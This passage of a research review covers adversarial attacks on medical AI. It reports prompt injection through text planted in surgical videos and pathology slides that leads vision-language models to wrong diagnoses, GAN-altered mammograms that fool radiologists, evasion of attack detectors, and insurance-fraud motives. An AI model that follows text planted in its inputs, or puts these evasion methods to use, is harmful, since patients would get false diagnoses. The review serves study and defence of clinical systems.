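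However, one comparison found a newer model less vulnerable than an older one on the same task. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) planted misleading text in 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 80% to 50% for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also sometimes warned about the inconsistent text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still too unreliable to use under attack, and both versions are now old, but the result suggests that vulnerability depends on the model and can decrease.

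Misleading text can also end up on a slide by accident. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found pen marks on an average of 18% of slides in five German pathology departments, and two thirds of the marked slides had readable text. They added handwritten labels to images of slides and asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o about the stage of a tumour, its spread to lymph nodes or its mutations. Accuracy was 0% for all three models when the label was wrong and 84% to 100% when it was correct.

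The correct labels are a useful control, which Güler and colleagues' test lacks. The models' answers followed both correct and wrong labels, so the text did more than distract them. The models also relied on the text when the task was not too hard for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the mutation in 93% of cases without a label, but it followed the wrong label every time.

Trusting a note on a slide is sensible to some extent, because the note usually comes from a pathologist and is usually right. A doctor would read it too, but would be expected to notice if the tissue contradicted it. When the researchers asked the models to flag conflicts, the models did so significantly more often for only one of the three tasks. Even the logo of an invented cancer hospital cut accuracy on the type of cancer to between 0% and 9% when it suggested the wrong type.

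### Planted text compared with calculated noise

Planting text takes almost no skill. The attacker needs an image editor and an idea of which answer they want, but no gradients, substitute model or queries. The universal pattern for tissue images took only 13 minutes of computing, but somebody first had to write the software and obtain a suitable foundation model. Once a group publishes such software or the finished pattern, others need much less skill to use it.

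Which attacks work also depends on the kind of model. Calculated noise can mislead any network that processes images. A one-word diagnosis works on a chatbot because the chatbot can interpret text, which a skin classifier trained only on images of lesions has not learned to do.

Visible text can be read by anyone who looks closely at the picture, while noise spread over every pixel may look like ordinary grain. Attackers can make the text less obvious, but this often weakens the attack. In Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of lesions when the text was clear and 14% when it barely differed from its background, though the faint text was about as harmful as clear text for GPT-4o and Reka Core. Zhang and colleagues disguised false text as device information on the screen. This misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as an obvious caption did, but had much less effect on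 the two Gemini models. Attackers can also put text in the image's metadata, which does not appear in the picture.

Adversarial training on pixel noise is unlikely to help against planted text, because the model is reading the text correctly. A defense has to keep the text from reaching the model or keep the model from relying on it. Güler and colleagues recommend deleting metadata, detecting text in images and having a dermatologist review every assessment, but they did not test any of these measures. Deleting metadata should be simple, but removing visible text is harder in hospitals because some of it is useful, such as a label showing which side of the body is pictured.

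Telling the model to ignore the text has mostly failed. In *A pen mark is all you need*, accuracy on images with misleading labels and logos was still 0% to 6.5% after an instruction to judge only the tissue. A reminder to behave ethically cut the success rate of planted instructions against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but did not significantly help the other three models in the *Nature Communications* study. Zhang and colleagues had models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether a patient was bleeding. Under attack, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67% but lowered that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

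## Whether radiologists and software detect altered images

Güler and colleagues recommended screening by software and review by a doctor. People often cite both as reassurance about attacks on medical models. Other researchers have tested how well doctors and software detect altered mammograms, X-rays and skin images, and the results depend heavily on how the attacker changes the image.

### Noticing an alteration and disagreeing with the model

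Faint noise calculated to fool a classifier leaves the visible lesion unchanged. A doctor looking at an attacked photograph of a benign mole will probably notice nothing odd, but will still see a benign mole and can disagree if the model calls it malignant. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that such attacks may be easy for an expert to catch.

This works only if a doctor examines the image and forms an independent opinion. Some systems, such as the eye-screening software that the FDA approved in 2018, give a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. A doctor may also defer to the model on a difficult lesion. A doctor who disagrees with the model can protect the patient but still miss the attack. The 2018 skin classifier got about one in eight clean images wrong, so the doctor would have good reason to attribute a false answer to ordinary error.

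Comparing the model's output with a doctor's reading does not protect against an attacker who changes the lesion itself. If software adds a convincing tumour to an image of a healthy breast, the doctor and the model may both detect one. The doctor would then have to notice that the image is false, which is a different skill from reading it correctly.

### Tumours added to and removed from mammograms

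Zhou and colleagues tested that skill with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which here alters images, and a second network that classifies images as genuine or altered. The two networks train against each other, and "adversarial" refers to this contest, not to an attack. The group trained one generator to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms and another to remove them from mammograms that showed cancer.

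The target was the group's own breast-cancer classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.82. On genuine images, it correctly classified 44 of 74 mammograms with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Altering these 363 correctly classified images changed the classifier's output for 42 of the 44 with cancer (95.5%) and 209 of the 319 without (65.5%), or 69.1% overall. Removing a cancer therefore changed the output more often than adding one. The classifier's bias towards "no cancer" may explain part of the gap, since it missed about four in ten cancers even without an attack.

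The classifier's output matched the altered images very well. When Zhou and colleagues counted an altered image as positive if the generator had added cancer to it, the AUROC was 0.94, higher than on genuine mammograms. As with false laboratory values, the output was mostly reasonable given the false input.

The group then showed 436 mammograms, half of them altered, to five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging. The radiologists judged whether each image was real, not whether it showed cancer. They then trained on 100 altered images, each shown beside its original and a picture of the differences between them. After the training, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

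| Reader | Years of experience | Altered images identified, before training | After | Genuine images accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Neither the readers' experience nor the time they spent predicted their accuracy. Readers 2 and 5 took much longer than the others but had the lowest overall accuracy.

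Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside. The table clearly supports this only for Reader 3. Reader 2 detected more of the altered images (up 14 percentage points) but accepted fewer of the genuine ones (down 16 points), so this reader had mostly become more suspicious. Reader 1 gained one point on altered images and lost nine on genuine ones, Reader 4 hardly changed, and Reader 5 got worse at spotting alterations.

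Half of the images in these tests were altered, a far higher share than any clinic would expect. Reader 4, the best of the five before training, wrongly rejected about 6% of genuine images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, a reader with the same error rates would wrongly reject about 600 genuine ones and still have a 29% chance of missing the altered one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the burden of checking false alarms may be acceptably low, but that seems doubtful at this rate.

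Radiologists might do even worse in practice. In an earlier session, all 100 images were genuine, but the readers did not know this. Reader 4 accepted only 60% of them as genuine, compared with 94% once altered images were mixed in. The group suggests that seeing fakes helped the readers recognise genuine images. A radiologist checking for fakes in a clinic would rarely have that help.

*Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study, also used a GAN to add and remove signs of cancer. Three radiologists judged whether images had been altered and gave a diagnosis, at two image sizes. On 60 small images of 256 by 256 pixels, two of the three did no better than chance at telling altered images from genuine ones. The third did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.66, but this reader's AUROC for recognising cancer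 fell from 0.85 on genuine images to 0.63 on altered ones. The other two recognised cancer about equally well on both, but less well than the third did on genuine images.

In the second test, with 72 images of 512 by 408 pixels, the GAN left visible grid-like flaws. The radiologists also knew roughly what flaws to expect, and they identified altered images with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97. Their AUROCs for detecting cancer still fell, from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69. A doctor may recognise an altered image without knowing what the original showed, so the hospital would have to find the original file or take a new mammogram.

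The flaws that made the GAN's alterations detectable in 2018 may not protect against later attacks. Zhou and colleagues used images with almost twelve times as many pixels, and their readers missed far more of the alterations. Clinical mammograms are larger still, and neither study altered one at full resolution.

### Wholly synthetic X-rays

Image generators can also create an X-ray without starting from a patient's image, and they need not target a particular model. This is therefore not an evasion attack like those in the earlier experiments, but it does test whether a radiologist would notice a fake.

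*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries judged 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The first set had 77 genuine images and 77 from ChatGPT. The second had 55 genuine chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, a specialised generator developed at Stanford.

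The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether anything seemed unusual, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported AI-generated images (Blum, 2026, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*). Each radiologist had 77 chances to become suspicious, but would have only one if a fraudster submitted a single synthetic X-ray.

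After the researchers warned them, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. The average on the RoentGen images was 70%. Years of experience again made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar result from a separate study.

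The generated images typically looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. Four chatbots, including the one that made the images, scored 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT set, so they were no more reliable than the radiologists.

Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists can compare an image with the patient's earlier scans and notes, which should expose many images that show a different body. This check is weaker for new patients and for altered mammograms in which everything except the tumour is genuine.

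### Software that looks for calculated noise

Software has done much better than people at finding faint noise, at least in laboratory tests. Ma and colleagues attacked classifiers for the same three tasks as the 2018 preprint, then trained detectors to separate the attacked images from clean ones. They found that medical images were easier to attack than everyday photographs, but that the attacks were also easier to detect.

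They give two reasons for the first finding. Medical images often have rich texture throughout, so a large area can influence the classifier's answer. They think it matters more that networks designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of everyday object are too large for a simple medical task. As a result, the loss rises steeply around each image, and a change of one brightness step can be enough to reverse the answer.

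The size of the difference is less certain. Ma and colleagues compare this one step with the eight or more that attacks on everyday photographs often need, but the eight-step figure comes from targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer out of many. Ma and colleagues attacked two-class models, which have only one wrong answer to produce.

Their explanation for the second finding is that a clean medical image activates a small, simple part of the network's internal representation, so the attack stands out when it spreads activity to regions unrelated to the lesion. A clean everyday photograph already activates a large area, which makes the same disturbance harder to detect.

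One of their detectors measures how close an image lies to familiar ones. The network converts each image $x$ into a list of internal numbers, $z(x)$. The detector compares this list with those of the training images $X_k$ in the class that the network has chosen:

$$\text{KD}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x'\in X_k}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

KD stands for kernel density, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the sum shrinks with distance. (The printed formula omits the minus sign, but without it, distant images would count most.) If $\sigma$ is 1, a training image at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.78, while one at 3 adds about 0.0001. A low total means the image does not resemble the training images in the class the network assigned it.

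The table gives each detector's AUROC for distinguishing attacked images from clean ones. "Internal features" is a classifier trained directly on the network's internal numbers, and "local dimensionality" uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours.

| Detector | Eye: FGSM | Eye: PGD | Chest: FGSM | Chest: PGD | Skin: FGSM | Skin: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
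| Internal features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.942 | 0.995 | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.648 | 0.927 |

On everyday photographs, such detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. The skin results come from few images, because the test set had only 107 and the group used only those the classifier had classified correctly.

Ma and colleagues also report perfect scores when they trained a detector on one attack and tested it on others, but they used the same images for training and testing. The scores show that the attacks leave similar traces, but not that the detector would work as well on new patients.

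### Attackers who know about the detector

Ma and colleagues calculated their perturbations to mislead only the classifier, without constraining the internal features to stay close to normal. PGD also tends to push the classifier's score much further than necessary, as it did on the 2018 chest X-rays. The detectors may have been recognising this excess.

An attacker who knows about a detector can look for a change that misleads the classifier enough but is unlikely to trigger the detector, rather than the change that misleads the classifier most. If they lack the detector's details, they can try a substitute, as they would for the classifier. Wang and colleagues used a similar method to defeat a defence that blurs tissue images.

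The second requirement makes the attacker's task harder and may require a larger perturbation or more queries. But a detector's score against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is little evidence of how much harder the task becomes. Ma and colleagues themselves note that newer attacks have wholly or partly evaded most defences. They suggest that an attack concentrated on the diseased region might produce features that no longer look abnormal. The GAN-altered mammograms may already come close to this, since the classifier ranked the false tumours even better than real ones.

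### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Before training starts, developers have to choose a perturbation budget. One that is too small gives little protection, and one that is too large makes the network less accurate.

Xu and colleagues tested adversarial training against four-step PGD with a budget of four brightness levels. The attack reduced the accuracy of their melanoma classifier from 87.5% to zero, and adversarial training restored it to 80.2%. On a retinopathy classifier, the same defence raised accuracy under attack from zero to only 25.0%, compared with 89.0% on clean images. The group also designed two variants, one that varies the budget during training and one that gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong. The better variant reached 82.8% on melanoma and 34.0% on retinopathy.

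The melanoma result may be less impressive than it looks. Xu and colleagues' comparison gives the defended networks' accuracy only on attacked images, so it is unclear whether the defenses reduce accuracy on clean ones. They also report that small, ordinary changes such as blur, rotation and noise altered the undefended network's classification 9.5% of the time, but that of one defended version 0.0% of the time. A network whose classifications never change may be very robust, or it may classify nearly every image the same way. If four in five test images were benign, a network that labeled every lesion benign would be 80% accurate with or without an attack.

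### Voting over noisy copies

*MedRDF*, by three members of that group (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021), proposed a defence that needs no new training. The software makes 10,000 copies of each image and turns scattered pixels in each copy black or white at random. It then replaces every pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes most of the specks. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. If the vote is too close, the software gives no answer.

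The idea is that an adversarial image is often surrounded by similar images that the network classifies correctly, so the network will classify most randomly changed copies of it correctly. The procedure took 3.8 seconds per chest X-ray.

The researchers compared MedRDF with three kinds of adversarial training. TRADES adds a term to the training loss to balance robustness against accuracy on unaltered images, and MART treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. The chest task was to distinguish COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and healthy lungs, and the skin task was to sort lesions into seven classes. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 network under a 100-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels.

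| Defence | Chest: clean | Chest: attacked | Skin: clean | Skin: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 95.2% | 65.0% | 71.7% | 55.1% |
| TRADES | 87.6% | 71.4% | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| MART | 94.0% | 74.6% | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| MedRDF | 91.2% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 64.1% |

With the median filter, MedRDF's accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays was 91.2%. The researchers' comparison lists 95.6%, which would mean that the defence did not reduce accuracy on these images. Their detailed results show that this figure belongs to a version with a different filter, whose accuracy fell to 54.0% under the same attack.

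MedRDF still looks by far the best on X-rays, but the comparison probably favours it. With a larger network, ResNet-50, it classified 68.7% of clean skin images correctly and 78.5% of those attacked with seven-step PGD. Since the attack raised accuracy, it cannot have been well aimed at MedRDF. The researchers probably calculated the perturbations on the bare classifier, without the noise, filter and vote. An attacker who knew about MedRDF could average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, much as the 2018 researchers averaged over many positions to make their patches.

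The skin figures are also weak because the researchers shrank the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, too small to show much of a lesion's structure. About two thirds of the images in this collection show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would score about 67%. A ResNet-50 trained with TRADES scored 66.9% on clean images and between 66.7% and 66.8% under every attack. It may have kept its accuracy under attack simply by calling nearly everything a mole. The number of melanomas that each defended model found would be far more informative than its accuracy.

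These results date from 2021, and the tests of defences for tissue images in 2025 and 2026 have not settled the matter.

### Errors on honest patients against protection from attack

A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy harms patients whose images nobody has touched. If it costs $c$ points of accuracy on clean images and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of attacked images is greater than

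$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

TRADES lowered accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays by 6.8 points and raised it on attacked ones by 71.4, so it would reduce total errors only if more than 8.7% of X-rays, or about one in eleven, were attacked. The threshold is 3.4% for MedRDF and 0.5% for MART. The test set had only about 390 X-rays, so MART's loss of 0.4 points amounts to one or two images and may be chance. Standard adversarial training showed no loss on this set. Even 0.5% would be an extraordinary rate of attack for a hospital, so a defence with any real loss of accuracy on unaltered images is hard to justify by counting errors alone.

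Counting errors ignores how much harm each one does. A defended skin classifier that misses more melanomas can lead to deaths, which is worse than the extra biopsies that result if it calls more moles suspicious. An attacker may also choose the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm. A strong defence might also deter attacks, in which case a low attack rate would be partly due to the defence.

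The harm from defending a model also falls on patients who have not agreed to it. If the defended model misses a melanoma that the undefended one would have found, the patient will probably never learn that a security measure caused the error. Finlayson and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, and it is strongest where no doctor checks the result.

Where a doctor is available, a defence can pass doubtful images to that doctor instead of guessing. MedRDF does this with a score based on the vote:

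$$\text{RM}=\frac{K\,(n_A-n_B)}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible diagnoses, $n$ is the number of copies, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the two most common answers. For the three chest diagnoses, the researchers set the threshold at 1. With 10,000 copies, a vote of 6,000 to 2,500 gives 1.05, so the software accepts the answer. A vote of 5,000 to 3,500 gives 0.45, so a doctor should look again.

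With ResNet-50, 7.8% of clean X-rays fell below the threshold. These included more than four fifths of the system's errors, and only 1.4% of all clean X-rays passed with a wrong answer. Using the score this way would mainly take up doctors' time, and honest patients would benefit from the extra review even without an attack. The score is less certain to expose a deliberate attack, because an attacker who took the noisy copies into account could aim for a wrong answer with a large majority.

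## Who would gain from an attack, and the insurance example

How much accuracy or staff time a hospital should give up to defend a model depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to attack it. In their 2019 *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues looked for such a reason in how Americans pay for health care. Under fee-for-service payment, a clinic earns money for each procedure it performs, while the insurer saves money on each one it refuses to cover. Insurers process billions of claims a year and were already using machine learning to check them, so anyone who could influence the software's output could influence payments.

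### A dishonest clinic and a melanoma classifier

The article describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma classifier rates a photograph of it as suspicious. A clinic that wants to profit from removing harmless moles can submit photographs of other patients' melanomas. The classifier correctly rates these photographs as suspicious, and the insurer pays to remove harmless moles from patients who aren't in them.

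The insurer could then check that each picture comes from the right patient. In the 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past submissions for images of the same person under another name. Either check would make it hard for a clinic to keep reusing pictures of a few genuine melanomas.

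The clinic then photographs the right patient's mole and adds calculated noise, as in the 2018 experiment. The noise leaves the patient's identifying features intact, so the image passes both checks, and the classifier labels the mole malignant. On this argument, a clinic would use calculated noise only after the insurer had blocked the simpler fraud.

A close-up of one mole shows little besides the mole, so matching it to a patient is probably harder than matching a retina or a chest X-ray. A new patient also has no earlier images for comparison. If the identity check often fails, the clinic can keep swapping photographs and doesn't need adversarial noise.

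A human auditor is another obstacle for attackers, because a plainly harmless mole still looks harmless with noise added. Finlayson and colleagues therefore expect attackers to choose borderline lesions, on which doctors disagree. An auditor who thinks such a mole is probably benign can't prove that the classifier was wrong, and a second auditor might agree with the classifier's diagnosis.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 moles a year, 100 of them borderline, and the classifier would approve removing 50 of the borderline ones. The clinic could gain another 50 operations by adding noise to the photographs of the other 50, and no single operation would look wrong. To gain more than that, it would have to risk altering photographs of plainly harmless moles.

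The insurer might still detect the fraud from the clinic's totals, a check that the article does not discuss. Laboratories normally examine the tissue after an excision. If 20 of every 100 moles removed at similar clinics prove to be melanomas, but only 10 of every 100 at this clinic, the insurer has a reason to investigate, even if it can't tell which photographs the clinic altered. This comparison would also expose a clinic that swaps photographs.

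The clinic could also get a higher score without altering any file. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, so someone with access to the classifier could take several photographs and send the one that scores highest. Finlayson and colleagues call this a possible ethical grey zone.

### Upcoding and the advice on metabolic syndrome

As evidence that the motive exists, the *Science* article describes how doctors and hospitals already inflate their claims. One method is upcoding, which means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one the patient received. Finlayson and colleagues call upcoding rampant and add that some doctors exaggerate the length of anaesthesia. The preprint cites a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

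The article estimates total medical fraud at $250 billion, a figure that deserves some caution because people hide fraud. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) states that fraud in traditional Medicare is difficult to estimate directly. It reports $1.8 billion in civil settlements and judgments for health care fraud in 2023, less than 1% of the article's figure. The two numbers measure different things, and much fraud never reaches a court, but either sum is large enough to motivate an attacker.

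The article's subtlest example concerns metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the claim. Doctors should instead bill for the separate diseases that make up the syndrome. (The article's footnote leads to a 2005 paper in *Diabetes Care*, not to the website, so a reader can't check the wording of the advice there.)

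Every code in such a claim is accurate, and the doctor has only left out another code that also applies. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that adversarial methods could automate the search for combinations of codes that insurers will pay for. Ye and colleagues later ran searches on disease models in much the same way, but they targeted a risk score instead of a payment.

These examples are good evidence that people shape their claims to get a particular decision, but weaker evidence that anyone would bother with calculated noise. The Florida dermatologist committed fraud by ordinary means, and the preprint discusses such noise only as a way for someone like him to get past a future image check.

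### Insurers, drug companies and doctors

The attacker could also be the insurer. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a rule that requires insurers to cover a vitrectomy, an operation inside the eye, whenever a deep-learning system confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer can't change the rule, but it could add noise to the images of mildly affected eyes so that the system misses the disease. Unlike a clinic's fraud, which leads to an unnecessary operation, this fraud could make a patient lose their sight. The *Science* article says that insurers seek to minimise payments but omits this example.

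A company running a drug trial might have even more to gain. The preprint cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion for individual cancer drugs four years after approval. If a regulator let an algorithm measure the tumours in a trial's scans, the company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that the algorithm reported smaller tumours. The scans would still come from the right patients, and the company could publish them with little risk that anyone would see the change. The *Science* article adds that some companies might do this to rescue a borderline result for a drug that could save lives.

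Doctors might attack a model to help a patient. The article describes a hypothetical insurer that uses a risk score to refuse opioid prescriptions, and a doctor who is certain that her patient desperately needs OxyContin. She could use an algorithm to find codes or phrases that lower the score and type them into the patient's record. The patient could then get necessary pain relief that the insurer would have refused, but if the doctor has misjudged the need, she will have bypassed a safeguard against addiction.

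### The lack of documented attacks in 2019

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where two of the co-authors worked, also wrote in its summary of the article that adversarial examples had yet to have a significant impact "in the wild". Neither source describes how anyone had looked for such attacks, and neither covers the years since. The later attacks on skin-cancer apps, tissue models and chatbots were researchers' own tests, so they are not examples of criminal attacks.

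A real attack could also go unrecorded. If a clinic added noise to an image to get a borderline excision approved, the insurer would see that the classifier and the doctor agreed. An investigator who later caught the clinic might record ordinary false billing without checking the image for noise. The absence of known cases in 2019 is therefore only weak evidence that nobody had tried.

### Slee's objection: an attack may be a correction

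Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to the idea of an "attack" itself. He defines a workaround as an intentional change to an input that makes a model correct a mistake. For example, if a classifier wrongly labels a melanoma benign, a doctor might alter the photograph until the classifier labels it malignant. The dishonest clinic alters a photograph of a harmless mole in the same way.

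Researchers can tell an attack from a workaround because their test images come with diagnoses. In practice, often nobody knows the true diagnosis when the insurer has to decide. The *Science* article acknowledges this and predicts that attackers will choose borderline cases for that reason. Slee argues that an attack and a workaround are indistinguishable in those cases.

He thinks that appealing to intent does not fix the definition, because machine learning cannot measure intent. Counting any attempt to influence a model's output as an attack, as some researchers do, would make anyone who puts effort into an appealing résumé an attacker.

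Workarounds are also common wherever software takes over decisions from professionals. Slee cites research by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who learned to enter clients' data so that a scoring system gave the decisions they thought the law required. He also returns to a survey of doctors cited in the *Science* article. The survey's report describes doctors caught between their duty to patients and insurers' coverage rules. It mentions a suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse claims and approve them on appeal, knowing that many doctors have no time to appeal.

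Slee concludes that treating billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the most likely attacker, means adopting the insurer's point of view. Storing a digital fingerprint of each image, as Finlayson and colleagues propose, would stop honest workarounds along with fraud, but it would not prevent an insurer from using the model to cut its payments. The doctor would become a supervised data-entry clerk, with less freedom to challenge the model when it is wrong.

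### What the article can answer

Slee's charge of one-sidedness is partly fair. The article discusses well-meant manipulation, in the opioid example and in its remarks on grey zones, and Slee acknowledges that it mentions the competing interests of doctors and insurers. But its recommendations don't cover insurers as attackers. The preprint is more even-handed. In it, Finlayson and colleagues give the retinopathy example and also suggest that a third party could process the original images, so that neither side could tamper with them.

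One reply to the claim that nobody can tell attacks from workarounds is that an insurer can forbid altered photographs without knowing the true diagnosis. A photograph with calculated noise is no longer what the camera recorded. A doctor who thinks the classifier is wrong can say so in the notes or appeal. If she alters the photograph instead, she hides the disagreement and leaves false evidence in the record, even if her diagnosis is correct. The same reasoning covers invented laboratory values and codes for diseases the patient does not have.

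It does not cover the doctor who rotates the camera or leaves out the code for metabolic syndrome, because nothing she submits is false. Someone would have to make a judgement about the patient to tell whether she has corrected the model or exploited it, so Slee's objection holds for these cases.

Slee also makes the technical point that in a model with many inputs, every case lies close to a boundary with every other class. But the tests with random noise showed that how close depends on the direction of the change. A doctor who takes a second photograph may well change the model's answer, but less reliably than someone who has the model's gradients.

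Telling doctors to appeal is a good answer to Slee only if appeals and reviews work in practice. Where they take months, a doctor with a patient in pain has a strong reason to find another way, even a dishonest one.

### What Medicare's reviewing software reads

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues called it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses before paying. In a 2025 survey of health insurers in 16 states, cited by CMS, 92% of respondents said they used AI and machine learning, planned to use them or planned to explore them. That figure doesn't show how many were already using them, or for what.

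It is also unclear how much private insurers let software decide. Patil and Hoadley, writing for Georgetown University, describe a dispute over Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternatives to traditional Medicare. Some plans say AI only assists clinical decisions, while critics contend that AI tools alone have made some of these decisions.

Traditional Medicare has published much more detailed rules for its own experiment, WISeR, which began in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. In each of six states, a private technology company reviews requests for certain treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck bones and skin substitutes (bioengineered coverings for wounds that will not heal). Mole removal is not on the list. A clinic can request prior authorisation, in which the company decides before treatment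 whether Medicare's requirements seem to be met. If the clinic skips this step, the company reviews the patient's records before Medicare pays.

The March 2026 version of CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2025) says every request must include the identities of the patient and doctor, procedure and diagnosis codes, the place and amount of treatment, and clinical documents specific to the service. For skin substitutes, CGS Medicare's *WISeR Model Q&As* mentions the diagnosis and history, wound measurements, progress notes and evidence that the patient has tried conservative treatment.

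The companies compare this material with Medicare's written coverage criteria. This task is different from diagnosing a mole, and a dishonest clinic could falsify other things, mainly words, codes and measurements. Clinics may also send requests by fax, which would probably destroy faint noise in any included picture.

### Who refuses, and who gains from a refusal

Under CMS's rules, software may approve a request, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The company issues the refusal. If the clinic treats the patient anyway, a regional Medicare contractor formally denies the claim, and the clinic or patient can appeal.

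In practice, the line between advice and decision is less clear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the document that launched WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* also doubt that the clinicians are an adequate safeguard, because people with heavy workloads often defer to software.

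The rule on refusals protects patients, but CMS does not require a human to review approvals, which leaves an opening for a dishonest clinic. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care, according to *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. A clinic that fooled such software could win an approval that no person had checked.

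In 2025 CMS was considering an exemption from advance review for clinics whose requests met the requirements at least 90% of the time. A clinic that kept up false documentation long enough might therefore also escape advance review, until a periodic check of its claims caught it.

The companies on the other side now have a financial incentive to refuse requests, because CMS pays them a share of the spending they avert. Hanson reports two limits on this incentive: a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. A company that wanted more refusals would have little use for adversarial noise, because it could read the documents more strictly. In March 2026, CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the company for Washington state, about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether it was following the programme's guidance. Checking images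 for tampering would not help with that kind of problem, so Slee's warning about one-sided controls seems sound.

Doctors can seek approval honestly under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), which calls for a decision within three days, allows unlimited resubmissions and lets the doctor discuss a refusal with a clinician who has relevant expertise. In practice, some decisions have taken much longer. Hanson describes a February 2026 letter in which CMS told the New Jersey company, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon replied that it had resolved most of the causes. Hospitals in Washington state said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

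Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes widespread delays and denials of care, as well as reports of harm to patients. She writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the campaign group that sued CMS for the records. Hanson is more cautious and concludes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

Research described by TechTarget found that use of the listed services fell by about 20% in the six states during the first half of 2026, compared with other states. The researchers could not tell how much of the missing care was wasteful. This is Slee's problem across a whole programme, since the payment data don't show whether a refusal was a saving or a mistake.

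### Whether calculated noise would be worth the effort

For a clinic that wants money from an insurer, calculated noise competes with easier kinds of manipulation.

| Method | What the clinic needs | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False code or clinical note | Access to its own records | Examining the patient, comparing the claim with other records |
| Leaving out a true code | Knowledge of the insurer's rules | Very little, because everything submitted is true |
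| Another patient's image | A suitable photograph or scan | A check of the patient's identity |
| An image edited to show disease | Image-editing or generating software | The original file, a new examination |
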